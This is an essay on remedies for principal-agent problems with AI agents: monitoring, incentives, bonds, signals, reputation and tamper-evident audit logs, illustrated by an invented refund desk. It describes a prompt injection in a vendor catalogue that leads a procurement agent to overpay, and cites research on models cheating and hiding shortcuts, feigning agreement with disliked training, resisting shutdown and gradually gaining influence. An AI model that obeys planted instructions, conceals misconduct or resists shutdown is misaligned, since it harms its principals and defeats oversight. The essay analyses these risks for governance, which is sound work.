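# Monitoring, incentives, bonds, signals and reputation as remedies for principal-agent problems with AI agents

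## The principal-agent problem and its five remedies

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things about the work that the principal does not. Shareholders have this problem with managers, patients with doctors, and landlords with tenant farmers. The economist Stephen Ross, who gave an early definition of the relationship in 1973, thought that practically every contract contains some of it. Economists have since developed several remedies, and companies now have a reason to try them on AI agents, which are language models given tools, memory and permissions so that they can carry out tasks such as answering customers or placing orders. Some of the remedies carry over better than others, and to tell which, we need to know what each requires when the agent is human.

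The standard account comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which defines an agency relationship as a contract by which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to make decisions. If both sides pursue their own advantage, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The paper's main case is an owner who runs his own firm and then sells some of the shares. While he owns everything, a dollar of the firm's money spent on thicker carpets costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5%, it costs him 95 cents and the outside shareholders pay the rest, so he spends a little more on such comforts. The temptation grows as his share shrinks. Jensen and Meckling suspected that more damage comes from the new ventures that a manager with a small stake no longer bothers to look for.

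They called the total damage agency cost and defined it as the sum of three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding means guaranteeing that the agent will not do certain harmful things, or will pay if it does. The residual loss is the money value of the harm that still occurs despite monitoring and bonding.

The residual loss rarely falls to zero. Jensen and Meckling assumed that each further dollar of monitoring prevents less misconduct than the one before, so a sensible principal stops while some misconduct remains. They compared calling the relationship wasteful for this reason to calling the world wasteful because iron ore is not free. They also showed that an owner who sells shares can bear the cost of his own later misconduct, because buyers who expect him to spend company money on carpets and other perks pay less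 for the shares. By the same logic, a company whose AI agent needs a lot of checking should have to charge less for it, but only if buyers can foresee the checking.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Unequal information often keeps buyers from foreseeing it. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the cases into hidden action and hidden information. In much of the literature, they are called moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from insurance.

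Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot see. In one of Arrow's examples, a patient goes to a doctor because the doctor knows more, and for the same reason cannot check whether the doctor took as much care as possible. The patient cannot judge this from the result either, since careful treatment sometimes fails and patients sometimes recover without it. If the agent's action alone determined the outcome, the principal could infer the action from the outcome, and there would be little left to study.

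*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the problem with an AI agent. A manufacturer lets the agent reorder supplies, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies, and before the monthly review it places forty orders at 20% above the market price. Anyone who checks can see the orders, but they can see the page and the step at which it changed the agent's choice only if someone kept a record of them.

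Nobody in that example was lazy or greedy. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that an AI agent's conduct departs from the principal's wishes even though the agent has no interests of its own. One reason is that nobody can specify an objective completely. A system told to resolve tickets quickly, for example, may close them unresolved. Another is that the agent works from material the principal never reads. The principal loses the same amount whether the cause is self-interest or a bad catalogue page, but the cause matters a good deal when choosing a remedy, because some remedies work on an agent's interests and others directly on its conduct.

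In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give three reasons why an AI agent's conduct is hard to observe. First, a model works from a limited amount of text, called its context window, which its supervisor usually hasn't read. Second, its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, can in principle be inspected, but it is very hard to work out from them what procedure the model follows. Third, a model typically composes its explanation for a decision afterwards, and the reasoning that came before the decision stays hidden. Good records can supply the missing text and perhaps some of the reasoning, but they don't make the parameters easier to interpret.

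Hidden information is what the principal doesn't know about the agent when choosing it. The usual example is the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the algebra. In a version with made-up prices, half the cars on sale are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a bad one, but they can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars value them at $8,000, so they don't sell. Only bad cars remain on the market, even though buyers who could recognise a good car would have paid more than its owner wanted.

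In *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) compare an organisation that adopts a language model to the car buyer. The organisation cannot see what a ready-trained model has learned, so it cannot tell how well the model will keep to the organisation's purposes. If the comparison holds, makers of careful AI agents will struggle to charge for that care, and some may stop taking it.

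Arrow used "hidden information" more broadly than this, for anything the agent has observed and the principal has not. In his sense, a principal can watch the action and still not know whether it was right. For example, a supervisor might read "refund refused" without the delivery record that the AI agent saw. For a company deciding which AI agent to buy, the narrower sense is the relevant one.

### The AI agent and the companies behind it

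The word "agent" can be confusing in this subject because economists use it for any party that acts for another, while computer scientists use it for a kind of software. The software combines a language model, which produces text and picks the next step, with tools for looking things up or moving money, a memory that carries notes between steps or cases, and permissions that limit what it may read and do. A failure can involve several of these parts at once. In the procurement case, the retrieval step admitted the vendor's page, the model followed it, and the permissions allowed the orders.

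Several companies may stand behind the software. The developer trains the model. The provider builds an AI agent on the model and sells the service, and one company may do both jobs. The deployer puts the AI agent to work. Last comes the user, who deals with it directly and who, as Kaltenpoth and Müller point out, may be a customer of the organisation or one of its employees. So the chain is:

developer → provider → deployer → user

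The deployer is usually the principal, and it relies on the provider much as the provider relies on the developer. The user may not be a principal. For example, when a shopper asks a shop's AI agent for a refund, the shopper wants the money, but the agent is there to act for the shop.

A deployer who complains that "the agent" let it down could therefore mean that the software misread a receipt, or that the provider moved the service to a cheaper model without telling anyone. Both are hidden actions, but only the provider has money with which to pay for its conduct.

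An AI agent may also delegate parts of a task to other agents. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if every handover loses 3% of what the principal intended, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. They assume the 3% rather than measure it, and their formula doesn't allow for later steps correcting earlier errors, but the calculation is still a fair reason to be wary of long chains of delegation.

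### A retailer's refund desk

Consider a retailer, invented for the purpose along with all its figures. It has bought an AI agent from a provider to settle refund requests, of which it receives 10,000 a month. The AI agent reads the request, looks up the order and the delivery record, and pays or refuses. It gets 2% of the decisions wrong, or 200 a month. A wrong decision costs the retailer $60, whether the AI agent paid a claim it should have refused or turned away a customer who was in the right. The monthly loss from errors is therefore

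10,000 × 0.02 × $60 = $12,000.

An employee can check a decision for $4.

If the retailer checks nothing, and neither it nor the provider spends anything on guarantees, its agency cost is $12,000 a month, all of it residual loss. If it checks every decision, and the checks catch all errors before they do any harm, the residual loss is zero but monitoring costs $40,000. The retailer is better off accepting the errors than checking everything, which is a small-scale example of Jensen and Meckling's point about iron ore. The example assumes the retailer already knows that the error rate is 2%. In practice, someone would have to check at least a sample of decisions to find that out.

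### The five remedies

Economists do not all classify the remedies the same way. Jensen and Meckling counted pay schemes as a form of monitoring, and Kaltenpoth and Müller treat a bonus as a form of bonding. It seems more useful to treat monitoring, incentives, bonding, signalling and reputation as separate remedies, because they fail under different conditions.

**Monitoring** means finding out what the agent does, through audits, formal controls or spot checks, and acting on the findings. The conduct has to be observable, and observing it has to cost less than the harm it prevents. Rauba and colleagues accept that a supervisor can collect an AI agent's tool calls and intermediate outputs, but argue that this helps only if the supervisor can verify them cheaply. At the refund desk, software can log all 10,000 decisions for very little, but it costs $4 to have a person read one and judge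 whether it was right.

**Incentives** tie what the agent receives to what the principal wants. Rauba and colleagues illustrate them with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a good find raises the miner's expected earnings from hard work by about $33. If that makes the effort worthwhile to him, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. Incentives work only if the agent responds to consequences. A provider with a contract to lose presumably does, but whether an AI agent does is an open question. Even among people, incentives are used less than the theory would predict. Arrow observed that a doctor's fee does not depend on whether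 the patient recovers, although medicine fits the model almost perfectly.

**Bonding** is a commitment made by the agent. In the strict sense, a bond is money or another asset that the agent sets aside in advance and forfeits if someone proves a stated failure. Jensen and Meckling used the term more broadly, to include managers who guarantee an outside audit of their accounts, post an actual bond against malfeasance, or accept contractual limits on their decisions. Software owns nothing, so in the refund case the provider would have to post the bond. Proving the failure also brings back some of the cost of monitoring. Limits on decisions remove the opportunity to do harm and require no assets, and a deployer can impose them on an AI agent directly through its permissions.

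**Signalling** is a remedy for hidden information. A signal is an action that reveals quality because it is harder or more expensive for a poor agent than for a good one. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 prize with Akerlof, used education as his example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that in his model a degree teaches nothing useful but takes able people less effort to obtain. Employers can still be right to pay graduates more, provided that the degree is demanding enough to deter less able people but not so demanding that it deters able people too. The retailer's provider might signal by promising to refund $60 for every wrong decision. With an error rate of 2%, that promise costs it $12,000 a month. A rival whose AI agent gets 10% wrong would pay $60,000 for the same promise, and would probably not make it. The uninformed side can also move first, which economists call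 screening. For example, an insurer offers a cheaper policy with a higher deductible, and low-risk customers choose it.

**Reputation** deters an agent from cheating when the principal, and anyone who hears of it, would take their business elsewhere. That future business has to be worth more to the agent than the gain from cheating once, and the agent has to remain recognisably the same party over that time. A surgeon with thirty years of practice ahead of her in one town meets both conditions, but a seller who can close an account and open another under a new name does not meet the second. Arrow thought that reputation, together with professional ethics, provides much of the incentive in medicine that fee schedules do not, though he placed it beyond the usual boundaries of economic analysis. Identity is the difficulty with AI agents, because a provider can replace the model and keep the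 product's name. The retailer may then be relying on a good record that a different model earned.

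## Deciding who can respond to a reward or a penalty

A wrong refund decision costs the retailer $60, and there are several ways to use that figure to change behaviour. The developer could treat it as a negative score during training, which would adjust the model's parameters to make such decisions rarer. The retailer could write into the AI agent's instructions that the agent loses $60 for every wrong decision, which would add a sentence to the model's input but leave its parameters unchanged. The retailer could also deduct the $60 from the provider's fee, giving the provider a reason to test its product more carefully or build it on a better model. Or head office could charge the $60 to the department that runs the refund desk and decides how many decisions people check.

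Before choosing a remedy, the retailer has to decide whether to change the behaviour of the model during training, the running AI agent, the provider or the deployer. While an AI agent is running, its model's parameters normally stay fixed. A deployer can influence the agent only through what it tells the agent and the tools, permissions and computing time it allows. The deployer's own behaviour matters too, because others bear some of the harm from its mistakes. For example, a shopper whom the AI agent wrongly turns away has an interest in how closely the retailer supervises the agent.

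| Remedy | Model during training | Running AI agent | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer scores sample outputs | Logs, spot checks, approval before payment | The deployer inspects test results and notices of model changes | Auditors or regulators inspect how it supervises the AI agent |
| Incentives | Scores adjust the parameters | Promises in the prompt, with little evidence of an effect | Fees that depend on verified results; the threat of losing the contract | Department budgets that carry the cost of errors |
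| Bonding | None: the model owns nothing | Limits on permissions, but no assets to forfeit | A deposit, guarantee or insurance policy | A guarantee or insurance for its customers |
| Signalling | None: the developer publishes the test results | None: claims about its own quality cost it nothing | A guarantee too expensive for a poor provider; a demanding certificate | A costly promise to customers |
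| Reputation | Past results help the developer choose a version | A past record that guides permissions, with no proven deterrent effect | Future sales that it could lose | Customers that it could lose |

The entries for the provider and the deployer describe ordinary dealings between companies and involve nothing specific to AI. Several of the entries for the running AI agent are controls rather than incentives. An incentive works only if the agent responds to it, whereas a $100 limit on refunds works even if no consequence affects the agent's behavior.

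### Kolt's objection

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that AI agents respond in the required way. He points out that the law and economics of agency developed around human beings, and he examines three tools from those fields: incentive design, monitoring and enforcement. Incentives work through self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise.

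He also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense does so because of his motives. But a customer-service AI agent that misstates the company's policy in an unfamiliar case lacks the competence to do better, and a bonus will not make it more competent.

This seems right about the software but less so about the company that sells it. An AI agent that misreads handwritten receipts will not read them better because $60 is at stake, but a provider that stands to lose $60 each time could buy a better document reader or send those receipts to a person. Providers could reduce much of the incompetence in their products with money and effort, and incentives are meant for that kind of problem. Some failures also have causes other than incompetence, since a model that conceals a shortcut was presumably able to report it. *Using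 deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding proposal on Manifund, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of a model with some cheating and concealing behaviour.

Kolt argues that AI agents will be expensive to monitor if they work at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to judge even with full information. He cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of asking people to supervise systems meant to outperform people. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and the damage could be widespread if everyone relied on them. He adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them.

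That last point depends on when the check happens. The check prevents the error, whatever caused it, if an employee reads the refund decision before the AI agent can release the payment, but a month later the money has gone. Refund decisions are also easier to monitor than a whole business, since each one is separate and a person can judge it for $4.

Kolt describes enforcement as ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties, or relying on informal sanctions such as disgrace. Ending the relationship may be expensive for a business that has come to depend on its AI agent, and a capable system might resist. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people because people value money, freedom and the good opinion of others. AI agents do not value these things by default. Kolt acknowledges in his footnotes that corporations raise a similar difficulty, and that companies producing AI systems may be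 highly sensitive to their reputations. A fine works on a corporation because the people who own or run it lose money. There are people behind an AI agent too, and Kolt includes liability among his three principles for governing AI agents, with inclusivity and visibility. His objection is strong against treating the software as an employee, but it largely does not affect the entries for the provider and the deployer.

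### What the economic models assume

How much the economic literature applies to AI is a separate question. In a debate around 2020, the economist Robin Hanson used it to criticise a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. Hanson read the scenario as an agency problem with enormous agency rents, which are the gains an agent makes because its principal cannot watch it perfectly. Economists do not normally find rents of that size, so he thought the literature counted strongly against the scenario. Christiano argued that ordinary rents would be enough, because the main harm comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated. Economic models of delegation estimate what an agent can extract from the job, but they cover little of what it does with those gains afterwards.

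Most of these models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. That assumption rules out the accidents that worry many AI researchers, in which a system finds a harmful way to meet its objective that nobody had thought of. In the procurement example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the manufacturer had presumably not considered that a catalogue page might contain instructions to its AI agent. We cannot use a model that starts from a complete list of actions to estimate how likely such an omission is. Very few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and most assume that a court will enforce the contract. Small changes in the assumptions can also alter the results a good deal, so the absence of a disaster in existing models is weak evidence either way.

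The assumption that agents work for wages may be the easiest to repair. Computing power could replace wages if the AI system values it. A retailer and a provider already come reasonably close to the standard assumptions, since the provider wants money and a court can enforce their contract. Before bargaining with the software itself, someone would have to show that it responds to the offer.

### Promises and threats in a prompt

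Researchers have tested for several years whether language models respond to incentives. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson ran principal-agent games with language models in *Of Models and Tin Men*. Around the same time, a social media post suggested that offering a model a tip produced better answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this with prompts that either said there would be no tip or promised $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The tipping experiment used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old.

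In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B reported more motivation before the task when the prompt promised money (85.0, up from 81.0), but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. When the prompt threatened a loss of money, reported motivation rose to 89.2 and answers became about 4% longer, without a detectable change in performance. A model's statement that it feels motivated is therefore poor evidence that it will do better work.

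*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model did eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus, 20 times each. The prompts varied in whether they offered money for correct answers and whether they asked the model to behave like a human participant, and neither made a detectable difference. The models always added correctly, so they could not improve on that task. But with the neutral prompt they solved only 25% of the sudokus and 27% of the counting tasks, so they had plenty of room to improve on those. However, the experiment capped each response at 2,048 tokens (small pieces of text), including any reasoning before the answer, so a model that responded to money by thinking for much longer would have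 hit the cap.

These offers all assume that money is the right incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, saving different animals, or adopting different policies. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted held-back choices with 94% accuracy on average, so the models had consistent preferences, judged by their choices.

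The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the offers. If preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect in this setting is probably small. Bigger differences in preference did not raise the win rate, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with no stated outcome. When Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason before writing their essays, the results were similar.

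The same models could produce better work when the prompt asked for it. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt included a passage about the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled". Length may explain some of this improvement, since models urged to perform well wrote more and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. The incident reports, for instance, grew by about 66 words. But the translations also read more fluently, and the grant abstracts scored higher on separate quality measures.

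However, when the prize was money for a harmful cause, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a consequence described in a prompt can affect the work if training has already taught the model to respond to it. They also report related work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Preferences may therefore affect some of what a model does, but Zhou and Ackerman did not find that models put in extra effort in return for a reward. Their experiments did not include the most advanced models.

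An instruction to check the delivery record before refusing a claim gives the refund desk's AI agent a specific step to follow, while a promised bonus for accurate refunds doesn't explain how to be accurate. The evidence also gives little reason to expect the promise to help.

### Three tests of a real incentive

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, offers a reason why such promises fail. An incentive, on this account, has to pass three tests.

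A reward must be contractible, meaning that the principal can set it as a definite quantity and the agent can observe it before acting. The promise "You will be rewarded" doesn't qualify because it states no amount and nothing enforces it. The reward must also depend on verified results, since a bonus for claimed success encourages the agent to claim success even when it has failed. Finally, the agent must consume the reward, meaning that the reward changes what the agent can do or what it gets at the moment of choice. A bigger computing budget doesn't meet this condition if the software cannot spend it.

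Suppose the retailer raises the AI agent's refund limit from $100 to $200 once employees have checked 500 of its decisions and found fewer than ten wrong. The limit is a definite amount, it depends on checked results, and the payment software enforces it. It passes all three tests if the agent can see the rule. Yet the agent might earn the higher limit without changing its behavior to get it. The rule would still be useful for screening and control, because it gives more authority only to software with a good record. The retailer could call it an incentive only with evidence that the agent made better decisions because the higher limit was on offer.

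Su supports the tests with the proposition that if two situations offer the same possible actions and the same payoffs, the best choice is the same in both. Su calls this trivial but useful for diagnosis. A promise in a prompt doesn't change the actions or payoffs, so it can work only by changing what the agent believes or through the model's general sensitivity to wording.

### Su's experiment: motivation or more computation?

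Su then ran 240 trials to compare the effect of incentive wording in the prompt with the effect of extra resources. There were 60 tasks, 15 each of calendar scheduling, table calculations, questions about documents, and planning, and a program checked the answers. The prompt was either neutral or told the AI agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, and the resources were either basic or enhanced. With basic resources, a small DeepSeek model had one attempt and a thinking budget of 1,200 tokens. With enhanced resources, the three more valuable kinds of task went to a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3,000 tokens, and every task got an external check and, if the first attempt failed, a second attempt with feedback.

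With basic resources, the agent succeeded on 90% of 60 tasks under the neutral prompt and 87% under the promise and threat. The drop of two tasks is statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.62). But the test had little chance of finding an improvement, because the agent failed only six tasks under the neutral prompt.

Enhanced resources raised the success rate to 100% with either prompt. The gain came from scheduling, where the small model's success rate had been 60% under the neutral prompt. Across all tasks, the improvement had a p-value of 0.032 with the neutral prompt and 0.008 with the persuasive one. Su's abstract gives 0.008 for the rise from 60% to 100% in scheduling, but the results section gives it for all 60 tasks under the persuasive prompt.

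The improvement was expensive. Token use rose by only 34%, but the larger model costs more per token. On Su's assumption that it costs four times as much, the total cost rose 4.8 times. The extra spending would give better value per dollar only if the cheap arrangement succeeded less than

1 / 4.8 ≈ 21%

of the time, and it was already succeeding 90% of the time. A company might still pay for the reliability. At the refund desk it would depend on whether the errors avoided, at $60 each, cost more than the extra computing.

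None of this is evidence of motivation. The enhanced arrangement changed the model, the thinking budget, the checking and the number of attempts all at once, and each of these changes could help software that doesn't respond to rewards. A different model did the work on three-quarters of the tasks, so the results on those tasks are not evidence that the original model responded to an incentive.

The arrangement also fails Su's own test of contingency, because the larger model and budget went to tasks based on their value, regardless of how well the AI agent had done before. Only the second attempt depended on a verified result, and the agent got it when it failed. In a better experiment, researchers would keep the model and budget the same, tell the agent truthfully that accurate work now will bring more resources later, and check whether its current work improves.

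Su counts an AI agent as responsive to incentives if changing at least one of its resources or payments changes the return, defined as the value of successful work divided by its cost. By that standard, any program that runs better with more memory responds to incentives. This measure is sensible for deciding where to spend money, but it does not distinguish an agent that works harder for a reward from one that works better with more equipment.

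Su also simulated longer working relationships, running each arrangement 20 times with 3,000 tasks per run. A fixed prompt with no incentives gave a return of 7.09. Su's full system, which assigns resources to tasks, checks results, pays bonuses and promotes agents with good records, gave 16.67 and cut the share of false claims of success from 33% to 12%. A bonus for unverified claims left the return almost unchanged at 7.12, and the principal made a net loss after paying the bonuses.

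But the simulated agent is a set of formulas, which Su wrote so that effort raises the chance of success and the agent chooses its effort by weighing the cost against its bonus, its prospects and the strength of the checks. The simulation shows what would happen if AI agents responded like that but, as Su acknowledges, cannot establish that real ones do.

Although the simulated agent was built to respond to pay, pay made little difference in the full system. Raising the bonus rate from 0.50 to 0.75 increased the return by 1.7%, which is within the margin of error, and changes to base pay and the value of continued employment had no detectable effect. Cutting the agent's permissions to nearly the lowest level reduced the return by 75%. Su's explanation is that the agent was already making a high effort, so more pay could add little. That may be right, but then the simulation mostly supports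 allocating tools and computing power carefully, which a company can do without any theory of what motivates software.

### Paying a model

Su notes that the experiment could not pay a language model. Some researchers have come close by donating money on a model's behalf. In one experiment, they gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a fictional training objective that it disliked, and offered it compensation for revealing its disagreement rather than pretending to go along. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) quotes one researcher's account of how they kept their promises with $4,000 in donations. Claude had named the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, as its preferred recipient, and the center received $2,000. Another $1,500 went to animal welfare charities and $500 to global development. The blog adds that the payments "don't work that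 well".

Keeping such promises may still have some value. Written offers to models are normally empty, and a history of real payments would make later offers more credible, but only if later models knew about the payments and believed the same terms applied to them.

In 2025, *Making deals with AIs* described a cash bounty, with a $100 prize pool, for models that report their own misalignment, meaning aims their developers did not intend. A December update in *Xodarap's Shortform* reported offers to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with five attempts per model. All of them declined every time and said they were aligned. It is hard to learn much from this, because the models may have had nothing to report, they may have been unable to tell, or the money may not have motivated them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need models they already know to be misaligned.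 The Manifund proposal would test whether an offer, such as a $100 donation for each problem revealed, leads models with known misbehaviour to reveal more of it.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* also raises the question of who the other party would be. It could be a single conversation, which soon ends, or the underlying model, which runs many conversations at once. An employee who works late for a bonus expects to be around to receive it, but if the retailer promises a reward at the end of the month, the copy of the model that settled Tuesday's refunds may no longer be running. Some researchers reply that it does not matter whether a model wants payment as long as its behaviour changes. A company could reasonably use that standard, but so far there is little sign that the offers change behaviour.

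### Giving AI systems something to lose

If AI agents do not respond to penalties because they own nothing, one possible answer is to give them property. Kolt mentions that the philosopher Matthew Oliver has discussed making AI programs legal persons with assets of their own, from which they could pay damages. Those assets could compensate a customer even if the agent had no interest in keeping them, but they could deter the agent from causing harm only if it wanted to keep them.

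Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for using rewards as a deterrent in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. It considers AI systems that have developed unintended wants which take few resources to satisfy. Developers could satisfy these wants, but withhold the reward if they noticed the system acting dangerously. The system would then have a reason to behave safely, and less to gain from escaping its developers' control. Redwood also thinks the system would be more willing to reveal what it wanted.

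Oliver objects that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, and Kolt agrees. Its designers would be creating the kind of conflict that agency law largely exists to deal with. If the refund agent kept 1% of the money it saved the retailer and cared about having it, it would gain by refusing valid claims. Kolt adds that an AI agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Su similarly argues that when incentives rely on continued employment, the more an agent gains from carrying on, the more it loses when its principal switches it off.

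Redwood and Oliver may disagree less than they seem to, because Redwood discusses wants a system already has, while Oliver discusses wants someone would have to give it. If an AI agent has no interest in money, paying it achieves nothing, and making it interested would create a new conflict. If it already has aims of its own, the conflict exists and payment might reduce it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that the preferences they measured in current models do not make those models work harder. But working harder on an essay differs from hiding misconduct or resisting a shutdown, and Zhou and Ackerman accept that other settings or later models could give different results.

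A retailer that uses software to decide refunds can make the provider pay for wrong decisions. This does not require giving the software a stake in the outcome, so the retailer does not need to know first whether the software can respond to a reward or a penalty.

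## Keeping an audit trail

To deduct $60 from the provider's fee for a wrong refund decision, the retailer must show that the decision was wrong and that the provider's product was at fault. The provider may answer that the retailer's refund policy or bad data from the courier caused the mistake. Settling the dispute requires an audit trail, which is a record of what an AI agent saw, what it had permission to do and what it did, complete enough to reconstruct the event.

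Logging costs little, but a company that keeps everything has to store it, protect it and find the right part when a customer complains. Much of that material will never help anyone judge a decision, and economics has a test for what is worth recording.

### Choosing the fields

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a principal who cannot see what an agent does and so ties the agent's pay to results that depend partly on luck. Agents generally dislike this risk and want more money for bearing it. Holmström showed that another measure is worth adding to the contract if it provides information about the agent's conduct that the existing measures don't, because the principal can then base pay more on conduct and less on luck. A measure that adds no such information only adds risk. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

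Suppose the agent is either careful or careless. Call the existing measure x and the proposed one y. The principal needs to know how much more likely a given pair of readings is under carelessness:

P(x, y | careless) / P(x, y | careful).

If this ratio stays the same for every value of y once x is known, y is useless. Otherwise y has some value.

A careful AI agent at the refund desk looks up the delivery record before deciding, and a careless one does not. Let x be whether the decision turned out wrong, and y whether the courier's tracking system was working at the time. The figures below are invented.

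| Tracking system | Careful agent wrong | Careless agent wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working (95% of the time) | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Down (5% of the time) | 20% | 22% | 1.1 |
| Status not recorded | 1.95% | 10.6% | 5.4 |

If the log doesn't record whether the tracking system was working, a wrong decision multiplies by 5.4 the odds that the AI agent was careless. If the log does record this, the retailer can treat a mistake on a normal day as much stronger evidence of carelessness, and a mistake during an outage as almost no evidence. A log of only the agent's own actions would omit the state of the tracking system, which the agent can't affect, even though it helps the retailer judge the agent.

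Some fields can also be left out under this principle. If the software reliably logs every lookup, the agent's closing claim that it checked the delivery record adds no information about whether it did. Neither does the outcome, though the retailer still needs outcomes to learn whether checking the record leads to better decisions.

In Holmström's model, the principal gets the extra measure for free. A log field takes up storage and may expose private details about a customer, so a field that is only slightly informative may not be worth keeping. Holmström's principal also uses the measure to set the agent's pay, whereas the retailer would use the log to set the provider's fee or the AI agent's permissions.

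Investigators of serious incidents need much the same fields. According to The Decoder, the evaluation organisation METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A company can answer the last question only if it recorded which safeguards were on, as well as what the AI agent did.

### One disputed refund

A customer asks for a $60 refund on a lamp that, she says, never arrived. The AI agent refuses and she disputes the decision. The retailer's log entry might look like this:

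| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 14 May, 10:42 | Which event is this, and what came before it? |
| Instructions | Refund policy, version 12: refuse if the courier recorded a delivery, unless the customer disputes the evidence | What had the retailer told the AI agent to do? |
| Input | Customer's message, stored separately under a reference number | What did she ask for, and what did she say? |
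| Model version | 3.2, in use since 2 March | Had the provider recently changed the product? |
| Permissions and checks | May pay up to $100; no human approval required | Could it have paid, and could anyone have stopped it? |
| Tool calls | Order found; courier record reads "delivered 11 May, photo attached"; photo not opened | What did it look up, and what did it leave unread? |
| Sub-agents | Message reader, version 1.4; summary reads "parcel missing" | Did another AI agent do part of the work? |
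| Conditions | Tracking system working | Did something outside its control interfere? |
| Decision | Refused; customer told that the courier recorded a delivery | What did it do, and what reason did it give? |
| Previous fingerprint | A string of characters copied from entry 48,212 | Has anyone altered the record? |

On 20 May an employee reads the customer's original message, which said that the courier's photo showed someone else's door. The second AI agent, which summarises messages, had left that sentence out, so the first agent applied the policy as though she had not disputed the evidence. The employee opens the photo, agrees with her and pays. He records the outcome in a new entry that refers to number 48,213 and leaves the original unchanged.

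The retailer now has a decent claim for its $60. Its policy covered the case, the courier's system was working, and the error occurred inside the provider's product. An employee who saw only the decision and the stated reason would probably have upheld the refusal, because the courier did record a delivery.

### Who holds the record

The provider usually produces the log because it runs the software, but it could lose money over what the log contains, so the retailer should receive its own copy as events happen. It is even better if the systems the AI agent uses write the entries. The payment software can record each payment and the order database can record each lookup, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent should not be able to change or delete log entries, since its job doesn't require it.

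A retailer with its own copy could alter it too. A hash chain makes alteration detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

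To build the chain, the software calculates the fingerprint of the first entry and copies it into the second. It then calculates the fingerprint of the second entry, including the copied string, and puts the result in the third:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1).

If someone later changes "refused" to "paid" in entry 48,213, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 48,214. Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, so the retailer should send the latest fingerprint every night to an outside party, such as its auditor. The auditor doesn't need to see any customer data, and can later detect a change to anything the retailer recorded before that night.

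A hash chain does not reveal entries that were false when the software wrote them, or events the software never recorded. To find those, the retailer has to compare the log with records someone else holds. For example, it could pick 100 refunds from its bank statement and look for the matching entries in the log.

### How long to keep it and who may read it

The retailer needs to keep the log for at least as long as customers can dispute a decision, and preferably for as long as a problem could go unnoticed. For some uses of AI, European law will also set a minimum retention period.

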